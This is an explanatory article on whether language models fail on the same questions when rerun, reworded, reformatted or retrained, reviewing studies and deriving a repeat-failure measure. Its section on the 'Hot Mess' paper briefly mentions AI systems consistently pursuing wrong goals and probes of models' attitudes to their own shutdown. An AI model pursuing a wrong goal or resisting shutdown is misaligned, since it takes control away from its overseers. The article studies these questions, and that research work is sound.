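# Does an AI model fail on the same inputs when the question is reworded, rerun or the model retrained?

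## What it means for a set of failures to be stable

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text, including answers to questions, from large amounts of existing text. Researchers usually test such a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. This share, called aggregate accuracy, doesn't show which questions the model got right. A model that scores 80 out of 100 on two runs of the same test may have missed the same 20 questions both times, or two sets of 20 with none in common.

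Whether failures are stable affects how a user can rely on the model. If it fails on the same questions every time, the user may be able to learn which ones they are and take them elsewhere. That isn't possible when the failures move around, though asking again will often produce a right answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can tell from accuracy alone whether an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, fails predictably on certain tasks or fails at random at the same rate.

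In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) describe two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model that gave the same wrong answer to a medical question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. A benchmark would record two identical errors. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B changed its answer, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. They argue that random errors erode trust but can be caught by measuring the model's uncertainty, whereas persistent errors spread misinformation and may have to be checked against an outside source.

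A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same across retrainings while many of its individual predictions change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared models retrained on different resamples of the same training data, using nine chemistry benchmarks. Two retrainings differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of individual predictions.

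### Failure sets and success probabilities

The failure set of a run is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong in that run. An input's success probability, p, is the chance that the model gets it right. A persistent failure is an input with p at or near 0. An unstable failure is an input that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong under changes that should not matter.

A chance requires something that varies, and several things could vary here. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is often shorter than a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. Above zero, the software uses random numbers to pick, and the sampling seed determines those numbers. At temperature zero, it always picks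 the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

The training seed fixes the random numbers that set the model's starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the order of its training data, so changing it means training the model again. The other possible changes are to the text the model receives. Paraphrasing rewords the question without changing its meaning. Changing the prompt format alters the layout around the question, such as punctuation, labels and the order of answer options.

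Greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt when the setup changes. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that rerunning 60 prompts on one fixed setup changed none of the outputs. But processing prompts in batches of four changed the text of 104 out of 150 outputs, because computers round numbers and batching rearranges the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. Commercial services batch requests according to load, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues still expect variation at temperature zero. Most such changes in the text don't make a correct answer wrong.

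So p is defined only once we specify what varies. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measure p across equivalent wordings, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", and call it accessibility. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measure it across training seeds, using fifty trained copies of each size of BERT, an early Google language model. A model can be steady under one kind of variation and erratic under the other. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 8B at temperature 0.7 on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two answers to different wordings. An input that fails on every resample may therefore succeed when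 reworded, so a claim that a failure is stable is incomplete unless it specifies "under resampling" or "under rewording".

### Two measures for a pair of runs

Take one input with success probability p and run the model on it twice, independently. The chance that exactly one of the runs is right is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). Averaging this over all the inputs in the test gives the disagreement rate, D, which is the share of inputs on which one run is right and the other wrong:

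D = mean of 2p(1 − p)

A change of this kind, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, is a flip.

Now ask how many failures come back. Both runs fail with chance (1 − p)², which is the same as (1 − p) − p(1 − p). Average over the inputs again. The term (1 − p) becomes the error rate, e, and the term p(1 − p) becomes half of D, so the share of inputs that fail in both runs is e − D/2. Dividing by e gives the repeat-failure rate, which is the share of one run's failures that fail again in the other:

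repeat-failure rate = 1 − D/(2e)

Often the two runs have different error rates, say because one of them used a worse prompt. Simple counting covers this case, with no assumption about probabilities. If a share b of the inputs fails in both runs, then e1 − b fails only in run 1 and e2 − b only in run 2. These two shares add up to D, so b = (e1 + e2 − D)/2. The share of run 1's failures that run 2 repeats is then:

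(e1 + e2 − D)/(2 e1)

This version is the useful one for published work because it needs only two accuracies and a count of flips. The accuracies alone barely constrain how many failures two models share. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example with one classifier at 90% accuracy and another at 91%. They differ on 1% of inputs if the better one fixes some of the other's errors and adds none of its own, and on 19% if their errors don't overlap at all. By the formula, the better classifier repeats 90% of the other's failures in the first case and none in the second.

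The mathematics comes from Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, on whether a majority vote among several programs written independently to one specification would be safer than a single program. They gave each input its own failure probability, the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. The chance that two programs fail together is the average of the squared failure probability across inputs. This exceeds the chance if failures were independent by the variance of the failure probability across inputs, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

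Translated into the terms used here, Eckhardt and Lee's result is:

repeat-failure rate = e + Var(p)/e

where Var(p) is the variance of p across inputs. So failures are stable to the extent that inputs differ in how hard they are for this particular model. Faghih and colleagues derive the mirror image for successes: the chance that a right answer survives a new wording is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

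AI-written programs also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote 48 versions of a program. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

### Three models with the same score

Three hypothetical models, each averaging 80% accuracy on 100 inputs, make the formulas easier to follow. Model A always fails the same 20 inputs and always passes the rest. Model B passes every input with probability p = 0.8. Model C always fails 10 inputs, always passes 70, and passes each of the remaining 20 with p = 0.5.

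| Model | Error rate (e) | Disagreement rate (D) | Repeat-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 1 |
| B | 20% | 32% | 0.2 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 0.75 |

Model C can be checked by hand. An average run fails the 10 hopeless inputs and half of the 20 uncertain ones, which makes 20 failures. The next run fails the hopeless 10 again and about 5 of the other 10, so 15 failures out of 20 come back. (Models B and C will not score exactly 80 each time. Their scores vary from run to run with standard deviations of about 4 points and 2 points.)

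Model B's repeat-failure rate of 0.2 is not a sign of stability, because its second run fails on 20% of all inputs, including 20% of the inputs that failed the first time. If failures were random in each run, the repeat-failure rate would equal the error rate, so a model with 50% accuracy would have a rate of 0.5 by chance alone. A repeat-failure rate therefore always has to be compared with the error rate.

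Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) built the correction for chance into the measure they used in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image-recognition networks with human observers. Their measure, error consistency, takes the share of inputs on which two observers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected from two independent observers with those accuracies, and rescales the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Models A, B and C score 1, 0 and 0.69. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure still depends on the two accuracies and is undefined when neither observer makes an error. The repeat-failure rate shares both weaknesses, but it has the advantage of measuring something a user might want to know, how likely a failed input is to fail again.

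Two runs can't show whether a model always fails some inputs. A model with p = 0.25 on 27 inputs and p = 1 on the other 73 has about 80% accuracy and a repeat-failure rate of 0.75, just like Model C, but there is no input that it always fails. Ten runs would separate the two, because Model C would fail about 10 inputs every time and this other model only one or two.

This limit affects how to read the results of *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications. Toles, Lu and colleagues made two sets of documents for each question and intended answer, then measured how much an error on one set raised the chance of an error on the other. The chance rose by a factor of 10.7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and by factors of 3.0 to 6.8 for the other models. Gemini got about 77% of cases exactly right. If its error rate was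 the same on both sets, the factor of 10.7 implies a repeat-failure rate of about 0.76.

The ratio shows that failures cluster on particular questions, but it cannot establish Toles and colleagues' conclusion that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs and not from random variation. Model C has a ratio of 12, higher than Gemini's, yet in an average run, half of its failures are on inputs it gets right half the time.

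### Reading published figures

Few papers report a repeat-failure rate. Most count the answers that changed, and the differences between these counts are easy to miss.

A model can change its answer without flipping between right and wrong, by replacing one wrong answer with another. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of compressing a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. They counted only flips. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their count by 19% on one multiple-choice benchmark and by 43% on another.

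In one of Dutta and colleagues' cases, Llama2-70b under a 4-bit compression scheme, 13.2% of the original model's wrong answers changed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. The other 86.8% stayed the same, and some of the changed answers were still wrong, so more than 86.8% of the failures repeated. If the changed answers landed at random on the three other options, only a third of the changes would be corrections, and the repeat-failure rate would be near 96%. Dutta and colleagues observe that the true share of corrections is usually somewhat higher than a third, so the rate lies between 86.8% and 96%.

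"Churn", the share of predictions that differ between two models, counts every change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) objects to. The better convention depends on the purpose. For someone who will act on the answer, it doesn't matter which wrong answer the model gives. It does matter for someone who compares answers to catch errors, because they can notice an error when the wrong answers differ but not when they are identical.

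Many studies try a set of prompts and report the share of inputs whose answer ever changes. Adding prompts can raise this share but never lower it. For an input with p = 0.9, the chance that the outcome differs somewhere among the variants is 18% with two variants, 41% with five and 65% with ten, although the input itself is equally unstable in each case. For Model B, the share of inputs that ever flip rises from 32% with two runs to 89% with ten. For Model C, it rises from 10% to 20% and can go no higher, since the other 80 inputs never change.

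Ganesh and colleagues use a measure of this type, which they call ambiguity. The open model GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 29% on the medical benchmark Med-HALT, with a spread across prompts of less than half a point, but its ambiguity was 52%. That figure accumulates over every prompt they tried, so it does not mean that half of the outcomes change between one prompt and the next. It also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which may be common in a model that is wrong 71% of the time. An earlier paper by Faghih's group, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), defines a "non-determinism rate" that has the same two properties, because it counts any set of paraphrases that draws at least two distinct answers.

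Results from Faghih and colleagues' later work show how much this choice matters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model solved 64% of its failed problems under at least one other wording, but only 28% under a majority of wordings. The same failures could therefore be called fragile or stubborn, depending on which number is reported. A pairwise measure avoids this problem because its expected value does not depend on how many variants the researchers tried. D is one such measure, and another is Ganesh and colleagues' self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts yield the same answer.

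Finally, a small number of samples makes outcomes appear to change even when nothing has affected them. Suppose someone runs Model C once on the original prompts and once on the same prompts with an extra blank line, and the blank line has no effect. On average, 10 of the 100 outcomes will still flip, or 32 with Model B. This is the noise floor, the amount of apparent change that finite sampling alone would produce if the tested change did nothing.

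Running each condition more often lowers the floor but does not remove it. If an input has p = 0.5 both with and without the useless blank line, the two estimates of p differ on average by 50 percentage points with one sample per condition, 37.5 with two and 12.5 with twenty. Adding more inputs does not lower the floor, because a study of instability averages the absolute sizes of the gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) estimates the floor from repeated samples of the unchanged prompt and subtracts it.

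Using few samples can also mislead in the opposite direction, making failures look more persistent than they are. Estimating p for each input from five runs of Model B and putting the estimates straight into the formula gives an average repeat-failure rate of about 0.36, when the true value is 0.2. This happens because the calculation in effect pairs some runs with themselves, and a run always matches itself. Faghih and colleagues describe the same bias for successes and how to remove it by counting only pairs of different runs.

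The noise floor also changes how to interpret their result for Qwen-3 8B. The disagreement rate was 17.2% when the question was reworded and 6.6% when it wasn't, so more than a third of the disagreement between wordings would have occurred anyway.

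## Asking the same question again: how much of the error is noise

The simplest test of whether failures are stable is to run the same model on the same prompt again. Even at temperature zero, where the two answers should match word for word, they often differ. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He reports giving the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

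### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

The variation begins with rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Rounding explains why adding in a different order gives a different result, but not why the order changes between runs. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab attributes the change to the size of the batch, which varies with the load on the server. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up their sums differently for large and small batches. Many engineers instead blame the parallel design of graphics chips, whose parts may finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the same matrix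 multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives results that are identical to the last bit. With replacement kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate speed test, compared with 26 for the standard ones.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the model's choice of token only when the top two are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small Qwen model made when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Only 62 choices changed, all of them where the scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. Such near-ties made up 4.3% of the choices. A long answer contains many of them, and once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too.

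### How often a rerun changes the outcome

When a model is asked the same question again, most changes in its answer affect only the wording. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports running 500 question-document pairs 50 times each at temperature zero. The exact wording varied 1% to 7% of the time, depending on the type of task, but a second model that compared the answers found the same meaning more than 99% of the time.

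In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured the effect on correctness directly by running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature zero on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Three runs were fresh restarts of the same setup, and two more used the same questions in a different order, changing which ones shared a batch. Accuracy was about 86%. Two restarts produced different text on 24.6% of the questions but differed in correctness on only 1.38%. Reordering raised these figures to 29.0% and 1.72%.

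If this model fails on a question once at temperature zero, it will almost certainly fail on it again. The formula 1 − D/(2e) gives a repeat-failure rate of about 95% for a restart and 94% for a reordering. If failures were random, the rate would be 14%, the model's error rate.

The exceptions are mostly long calculations. Reordering flipped about 6% of the outcomes on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% on MMLU. In another case, Rane switched on a feature that reuses stored computation for prompts with the same beginning. All three restarts had correctly answered 26 to a school word problem. With the feature on, the response matched the earlier text for the first 46% of its characters, then added one word to a restated sentence, and the calculation that followed ended at 13.

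Rane repeated the experiment with kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, and neither restarting nor reordering changed any tokens. These kernels reduced speed by only about 4% in that test. With the standard kernels, lowering the precision of the model's working memory to 8 bits per number flipped 3.36% of outcomes, which brings the repeat-failure rate down to about 88%. Accuracy hardly changed, because 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong compared with the first restart.

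A smaller test in *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) found an effect of similar size. Processing 225 multiple-choice questions in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed five or six of a Qwen3 model's answers and moved its score by at most three questions. Commercial services can be less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two OpenAI models to judge other models' answers and counted how often a verdict changed on repetition. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut this flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper suggests that batching and rounding on OpenAI's servers likely cause the remaining flips, but outsiders can't check this.

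Rane's 95% probably doesn't carry over to reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across setups. The standard deviation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, was 1.71 points.

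For comparison, the percentage of heads in 30 independent coin tosses would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Twelve setups give only a rough estimate, but the reasoning model clearly did not fail the same problems each time. When Yuan and colleagues did the arithmetic with 32 bits per number instead of 16, the variation on these problems disappeared. The reasoning model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, whereas Rane's limit was 4,096 or less.

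### A hundred attempts at each question

With more repeats, a study can measure how often a model fails each question. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times at temperature zero. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level biology, physics and chemistry. With their standard prompt, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly on all 100 attempts, about 36% on at least 90, and about 47% on at least 51. It was therefore usually right but failed at least once on roughly one question in six. A test with a single run would by chance count some of those questions as failures and others as successes.

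These thresholds are too coarse to determine the repeat-failure rate, because they don't show how the model did on the other 53% of the questions. The rate could be as high as 98% if the model failed those questions every time, or as low as 47% if it got each of them right about half the time. The success counts for each question would be enough to calculate the rate.

### Splitting the error into bias and variance

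Most people use language models at temperatures above zero, where random token choices add to the variation caused by rounding. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error comes from this kind of variation. They were interested in safety, because a powerful AI system that consistently pursues a wrong goal poses a different danger from one that fails in a new way each time. They expect the second kind to cause something more like industrial accidents.

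They borrowed a standard tool from statistics, the bias-variance decomposition. Researchers usually apply it to many retrained copies of a model, but Hägele and colleagues applied it to many answers from one fixed model. For each question they computed the model's average answer. Bias is the distance from that average to the correct answer, and variance is the typical distance of a single answer from the average, so that

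error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as the share of total error, over a set of questions, that is variance. A score of 0 would mean that the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 would mean that none of its error is systematic.

The link to the repeat-failure rate is easiest to see in their programming experiment. They used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. Suppose the model's code passes a given test with probability p. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Adding these up over many tests and dividing gives

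error-incoherence = D/(2e) = 1 − repeat-failure rate

apart from the weighting, since each programming task counts equally however many tests it has. Of the three hypothetical models with 80% accuracy, Model A would score 0 and Model C 0.25. Model B, whose failures are pure chance, would score 0.8 and not 1. In general, a model that fails purely at random gets an error-incoherence equal to its accuracy, so the chance level rises as models improve.

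Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, a selection from the summer of 2025. The tasks were SWE-bench, GPQA, MMLU and a set of safety questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own shutdown. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and collected three answers with each set, so part of what they count as variance on those benchmarks comes from changing the prompt. For SWE-bench and the safety questions, they reran the same prompt.

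### Longer reasoning goes with less repeatable errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length, or by its number of actions for SWE-bench, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, for all the models and on all the benchmarks. The safety questions are weaker evidence than the rest, because the paper shows multiple-choice results only for the question sets with a noticeable trend.

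*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the original paper's experiments aren't enough to establish its conclusion. Question difficulty is one rival explanation, because models reason longer about harder questions and get fewer of them right. Sorting by reasoning length therefore also sorts by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge.

They also split the model's answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave the same result. Differences between questions can't explain the higher incoherence, because both halves contain the same questions.

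Long reasoning still may not cause the inconsistency, because a model may write more on attempts where its reasoning has gone wrong. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may reason, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This supports the second explanation, since a higher budget should have raised error-incoherence if length itself were the cause.

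Averaging repeated answers can remove the variance but not the bias. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for every option each time, and averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias did not change.

### Does a larger model fail less consistently?

The second finding, on model size, is the disputed one. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, with the questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models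 did not.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the measure could produce such a rise by itself. In these experiments each answer is a single letter, and the "average answer" is a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities together instead of adding them. The result of that multiplication lies almost entirely on the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias is practically zero and the formula assigns all of the error to variance, however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues show that over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly

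(answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (answers that are wrong)

They checked this by running made-up votes through the original paper's code for two models that each depart from their usual answer once in 9 answers. The model that is correct 8 times gets the maximum score, 1.000, while the model that gives the same wrong answer 8 times and the correct one once gets 0.125.

An example with two questions and ten answers to each is enough to show the effect on a comparison of sizes. The example assumes that all the wrong answers to a question are the same letter.

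| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Answers that differ from the usual one | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 6 right, 4 wrong | 2 right, 8 wrong | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0.5 |
| Large model | 9 right, 1 wrong | 8 right, 2 wrong | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.0 |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small one, but its score is twice as high. The score is defensible as a description of the errors, because a majority vote among the large model's answers would correct every mistake, while a vote among the small model's answers would still get question 2 wrong. But the higher score does not mean that the large model is less consistent.

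The repeat-failure rate also falls, from 0.67 for the small model to 0.17 for the large one. Chance alone would give 0.60 and 0.15, so both models repeat their failures only slightly more often than expected by chance, and nearly all of the drop comes from the large model's higher accuracy.

Graham and colleagues then measured the consistency of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models in four other ways:

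- how widely the answers to a question spread over the options (their entropy)
- how often two answers to the same question differ
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four figures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on the full GPQA set and on its hardest fifth. Larger models therefore vary less on hard questions, though variation could still make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

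The criticism mostly doesn't affect the finding on reasoning length. Graham and colleagues re-measured only the comparison of model sizes. The flaw they identified also makes the effect of length look smaller, because it inflates scores where accuracy is high, and accuracy is lower on questions with longer reasoning. In the within-question comparison, accuracy was about the same in both halves. The main GPQA results for Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models also used probabilities for each option instead of single letters, so the approximation above doesn't apply to them directly.

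The SWE-bench results use squared distances, which avoid the extreme behaviour of the geometric mean but share the milder problem that the chance level equals the accuracy. Comparing how erratically two models fail on SWE-bench would therefore require correcting for accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have answered this re-analysis, but one of them had already accepted some earlier criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a writer using the name RobertM complained that the technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word, and that the paper and its blog post switch between the two. In the comments on the post, that author agreed that the term had caused confusion, preferred "cross-sample error-consistency", and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI.

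Another author apologised for parts of the blog post but defended the paper, saying that two of its three experiments on intelligence show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. In one, 11 people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence or by coherence. In the other, very small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) learned to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure, and their bias shrank faster than their variance as they grew. Neither experiment tested a language model on questions. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls error-incoherence's relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and the result on long tasks their most robust finding.

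### Contradiction is not the same as error

Graham and colleagues make the more basic objection that variation is not necessarily a sign of incoherence. A model may vary because a question is ambiguous, or because it has no preference between the options but must pick one. Hägele and colleagues show that Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. We can't tell from those answers whether the model held conflicting views or no view. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment on whether models value lives in some countries above lives in others. When a different team later added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

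Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions on which neither excuse seems plausible. One comes from a person who has had four beers in two hours and wants to hear that driving home is fine. Another asks what tools the model has access to. The researchers asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each set of 20 answers side by side and sorted them into positions that no one person could sincerely hold at the same time.

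Each of the 16 models took the same position in all 20 answers on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues also report the average entropy of the positions, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.20 when one answer in 20 dissents. The average was 0.06, equivalent to one dissenting answer on about 30% of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 that earlier researchers had trained to write insecure code scored 0.89, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was.

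These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that gave the same false answer 20 times would count as perfectly consistent, so a rate of 94% doesn't show how many failures persist. Graham and colleagues also designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they don't claim it proves the 16 models coherent.

The single-position rate also depends on the number of samples, as does any count of inputs whose answer ever changes. If a model takes a position 2% of the time, that position will be missing from a set of 20 answers two times out of three, so the rates would probably have been lower with more samples.

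## Reordering and reformatting the prompt: steady scores, changing answers

Rerunning a model keeps the prompt the same, but in practice the same question often appears in a different layout, with the answer options reordered or labelled with numbers instead of letters. Early work on such changes focused on scores. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested several open models on prompts with a few worked examples, changing only the formatting. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the sensitivity.

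If accuracy falls by 76 points, at least 76% of the inputs have gone from right to wrong, so the set of failures must have changed. A score that hardly moves is harder to interpret. Ganesh and colleagues studied this case with 16 open models of up to 30 billion parameters and eight benchmarks of factual knowledge. On Med-HALT, the medical benchmark, they gave the models each question with its five options in 20 different orders. On TruthfulQA, they tried 50 different orders of the six example questions and answers that precede the real question.

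Most models' accuracy on Med-HALT varied by less than one point between orders, but the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once, called ambiguity, ranged from 31% to 70%.

### Same score, different behaviour

Two of Meta's models show most clearly that models with similar, steady scores can differ in how many answers they change. On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.84% with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and Llama3-8B-Instruct averaged 34.55% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer to 60.54% of the questions at some point, while Llama3-8B-Instruct did so for only 31.03%.

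A steadier model can be less accurate. Llama3-8B was more accurate (40.06%) than the second model, its instruction-trained version, but less steady (48.28% ambiguity). Bloom-7.1B changed almost no answers on FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, with an ambiguity of 0.61%. Its accuracy was 50.03%, so it was most likely giving nearly every claim the same label.

### How many failures move

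Some of the changes included in ambiguity are from one wrong answer to another, so they don't affect which questions the model fails. One of Ganesh and colleagues' examples of "randomness" is a question about which muscles an injury is most likely to affect. Llama3-8B-Instruct switched between three answers as the order of the options changed, but all three were wrong, which makes this a persistent failure in the terms used here.

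The published figures set a lower limit on the repeat-failure rate. A question can enter or leave the failure set only if its answer changes, so for Llama2-13B-Chat at most 60.54% of the questions can do so. Such a question adds most to the disagreement rate, D, if the model gets it right in 10 of the 20 orders. For two different orders, the chance that the model gets it right in one and wrong in the other is then 10/19, or 52.6%. D is therefore at most 60.54% × 52.6%, or 31.9%. With an error rate, e, of 65.16%, the formula 1 − D/(2e) gives a repeat-failure rate of at least 75%.

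The same calculation for both models on two benchmarks gives:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Ambiguity | Repeat-failure rate, at least | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Med-HALT | 34.84% | 60.54% | 75% | 65% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.55% | 31.03% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 32.97% | 21.79% | 91% | 67% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.34% | 17.14% | 92% | 61% |

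If Llama2-13B-Chat fails a Med-HALT question in one order, it will fail it in another order at least three times out of four, even though it has the higher ambiguity of the two models. Chance alone would give 65%, which makes this result less impressive.

These figures alone would allow a rate of 100%, because Llama2-13B-Chat could answer the same 34.84% of the questions correctly in every order and switch only between wrong answers on the rest. Ganesh and colleagues' other results make that unlikely. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models with accuracies of 25% to 30% gave consistently correct answers to only 15% to 20% of the questions, so roughly a third or more of their correct answers were to questions they did not reliably get right.

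### Persistent errors and guesses

Ganesh and colleagues separate persistent errors from guesses using each question's self-consistency, the chance that two prompts lead to the same answer. They call a question "prompt-agnostic" if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With 20 prompts, the model must give the same answer at least 18 times. If that answer is wrong, the question is a prompt-agnostic error. Questions below the threshold count as randomness, even those the model usually gets right.

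Most errors on TruthfulQA were prompt-agnostic, while Med-HALT had far more randomness. This is likely because TruthfulQA's questions are based on misconceptions that appear many times in the web text used to train models. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing Rosa Parks when asked who was first to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

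On Med-HALT, the same model often changed its numerical answers when the options were reordered. Asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, it chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the order, which looks like guessing. Not all of the persistent errors on Med-HALT reflect false beliefs, though. Some questions refer to a photograph that the benchmark doesn't include, and the model may pick the more common diagnosis each time.

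Ganesh and colleagues did not make the same change to both benchmarks, which weakens the comparison between them. The TruthfulQA prompt doesn't list the options. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and takes the most probable one. A model biased towards the first option on a list would be unstable on Med-HALT, but this bias could not affect its answers on TruthfulQA. Some of the difference between the benchmarks may therefore come from the type of change rather than the type of error.

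Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 moves errors from the persistent group to the random one, and lowering it does the reverse. Ganesh and colleagues report that their broader conclusions hold at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, including a finding that common error detectors respond more to inconsistency than to incorrectness.

### Looking up documents adds another source of change

A common remedy for factual errors is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the text it finds to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia articles and a search method that matches words. They tested it on FEVER and on Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark in which the model must pick the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, using ten machine-written paraphrases of each prompt.

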